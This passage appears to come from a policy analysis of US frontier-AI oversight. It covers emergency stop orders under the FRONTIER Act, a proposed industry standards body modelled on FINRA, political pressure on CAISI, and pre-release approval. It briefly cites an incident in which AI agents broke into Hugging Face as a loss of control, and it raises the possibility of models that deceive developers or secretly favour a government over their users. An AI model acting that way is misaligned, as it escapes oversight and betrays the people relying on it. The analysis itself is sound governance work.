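|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
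| 3 | The verifier tells the Secretary, who issues a provisional order that takes effect at once |
| 13 | The lab's time to request a hearing runs out |
| 43 | The Secretary must have decided the lab's challenge |
| 48 | The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 138 | A final order issued on day 48 expires unless the Secretary renews it on fresh findings |

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary must normally give the lab a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary must also state what would end the order, and at the hearing must share the information behind it and show that the evidence supports it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, and courts generally cannot intervene until there is a final order. A lab could therefore lose up to 45 days to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it.

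The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning. A verifier could meet its own 72-hour deadline and then wait indefinitely while the lab carried on. State attorneys general can ask to receive these warnings, so they might notice the delay, but they could not issue a stop order.

The trigger is also very high. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, but the Secretary could have stopped the agents only after finding that they threatened harm on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the bill for requiring wide reporting but reserving its strongest powers for catastrophic risk.

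A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that either limit would exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

The FRONTIER Act has little force below the emergency threshold. A lab must say how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, but the July text sets no penalty for rejecting them. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have the power to make labs fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan proposed such a power on November 19.

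The bill's coverage could also weaken over time, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If labs learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models would fall below the threshold.

The bill has not become law and will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In *Priorities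 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

On July 14 Hassabis proposed an American-led, industry-funded body that would work with government to test frontier models. Labs would submit new models for a review of up to 30 days before release. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), the body would write its own benchmarks for risks such as cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* adds that it would cover American and foreign models, open and closed, and test whether users could bypass their safeguards.

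Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other labs, and wanted the watchdog running by the end of the year. Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that Altman and Nadella praised the idea. Their support makes the watchdog easier to start, but it is also a reason to check how much the watchdog could require of them.

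Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and settles disputes. Members' fees fund it, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

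FINRA's strength comes largely from the law behind it. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, so a firm that dislikes an investigation cannot resign and keep trading. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. Without a similar law, a lab could leave an AI standards body or ignore it.

A private body might not be able to stop a lab by itself, even if a law authorized it to. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that expulsion without government review probably violated the Constitution. A safer design would have the standards body test the model and a public official order any stop.

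An industry body for AI would have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms. If ten labs funded it and the largest paid 30% of its costs, losing that lab's support could cripple it. Compulsory fees would help, but a few labs would still employ most of the people qualified to write its tests.

FINRA's record is mixed. In a 2019 study of American financial advisers, based mostly on FINRA's public database, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found new work in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA had made misconduct visible but had not kept many offenders out of the industry. The study could not show whether a government agency would have done better.

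FINRA also missed a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford. A review that FINRA commissioned found that its staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One obstacle was doubt about whether the investments fell within FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI body that reviewed only releases could have similar doubts about whether it could act on a dangerous model that a lab had not released. The SEC, a public regulator, did no better than FINRA, since its examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997 and it did not charge him until 2009.

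### How a public governor can be switched

A lab cannot fire a public regulator, but it can persuade politicians to weaken one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, shows how easily a government can change its own overseer of AI labs.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration reorganised and renamed it in 2025, and gave its mission more emphasis on innovation. In 2026 it lost two directors within three months. The first, Collin Burns, had to leave after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. An official said that Fall's appointment was always temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

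A former lab employee may have a conflict of interest. A published rule covering former employees of every lab would address this more fairly than removing someone already in the job. Replacing directors often can also weaken an agency, even if no one intends it, because each new director needs time to learn what the staff are testing and why.

Congress controls CAISI's funding. A draft bill in June would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could cut it later. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that, since CAISI has no legal power to regulate, it could supply trusted testing methods while other officials handle enforcement.

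CAISI also depends on the labs' cooperation, because it cannot compel them to provide models. A regulator that used a lab's model to search records and draft rules would depend on that lab too, because recalling the model would disrupt the regulator's own work. A regulator should be able to change suppliers quickly, and should not use a lab's model to investigate that lab.

Companies can lobby for milder rules before an agency exists. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Labs know things that lawmakers need to know, so their involvement is not in itself a sign of capture. It becomes more worrying when critics have no comparable access.

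Lawsuits can add to the pressure. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group complaining that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

A federal law could also replace several regulators with one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations. Companies would benefit from a single set of rules, and the federal rules would be stronger in some respects. But if a later administration neglected the federal rules, states could not easily fill the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)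 explains that Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws survive.

### When the government benefits from the flaw

A regulator under a president's control may have little reason to look for flaws that help the president. If a widely used model praised the government's policies and gave weaker help to the government's critics, officials might be slow to investigate or might call the model neutral. They would have even less reason to expose a model that secretly put the president's interests ahead of its users'.

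The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." This avoids having the Commerce Department judge military and intelligence operations, but it also prevents the Secretary from using the emergency power against a danger that comes only from lawful federal activity.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary sole authority to stop a model, which raises a related concern about conflicts of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about the chipmaker's exports. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the department says it followed proper procedure in the case that drew the most criticism.

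Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, which would help it notice an order meant to punish a company. Congress would find it harder to notice a danger that the Secretary had decided to ignore, so somebody outside the executive branch should also be able to commission tests. Outsiders can test for simple political bias fairly easily by asking a model the same questions with the parties' names swapped, but finding a hidden loyalty may require access to the model's training records and internals.

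### Approval before release

Some lawmakers want models to pass a government test before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a lab would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing.

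The best argument for mandatory approval is that the lab has to produce the evidence. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models, one of which is dangerous. The tests clear 12 and are inconclusive for the other eight, including the dangerous one. If the government must prove danger before it can act, labs release all 20. If labs must prove safety, the government holds back eight models, seven of them harmless. If delaying a harmless model costs $200 million, the seven delays cost $1.4 billion. Approval is then worthwhile if the dangerous model would have caused more harm than that.

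In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug never went on general sale in America, but in other countries thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it were born with severe defects.

Critics can argue that regulators get more blame for the harm they allow than for the benefits they delay. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the Food and Drug Administration because patients were dying while promising drugs awaited approval. A slow AI regulator could similarly delay tools that help doctors or protect computer systems.

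Another difficulty is that no test can reliably show that a model will not deceive its developers, whereas drug trials can measure how often a medicine harms people. A strict approval process might therefore become an unintended ban, and a lenient one could make an unsafe model look officially safe.

These objections are strong against requiring approval for every new model, but weaker when a mistake would be both catastrophic and irreversible. A reasonable compromise would require approval before a lab publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, or gives such a model wide powers inside the company. Minor updates could go ahead without approval. The regulator would need to decide by a deadline, using published criteria, and its decisions would need to be open to independent appeal.

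### Public and industry-funded bodies on the four conditions

A regulator with legal powers can have strong visibility because it can demand records that a lab would prefer to hide. Its staff must still be able to understand those records, and low government pay makes experts hard to recruit. An industry-funded body could pay more, but its visibility would be moderate at best because, without legal powers, it would see only what the labs agreed to show.

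A public regulator is also potentially strong on contestability, since labs can challenge its decisions in court. The public has a weaker position. The FRONTIER Act lets anyone report a serious incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to review reports from the public. Under an industry body, outsiders would need a public agency to appeal to, as FINRA's members have in the SEC. Without one, labs could challenge the body's tests much more effectively than anyone else could.

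Legislatures are slow, but a regulator with emergency powers can act within hours. The weak point is the decision to use those powers, especially when only one politician can make it. An industry body could update its tests faster than Congress can change a law, but a review before release comes too late to prevent problems during training.

Labs cannot easily dismiss a public regulator directly, but it has little protection against a hostile president or Congress. An industry-funded standards body is more independent of politicians but less independent of the labs that fund it. Combining the two would help only if neither could silence the other. For example, the standards body could publish its warnings without the government's permission, and the regulator could run its own tests even when the standards body found nothing wrong.
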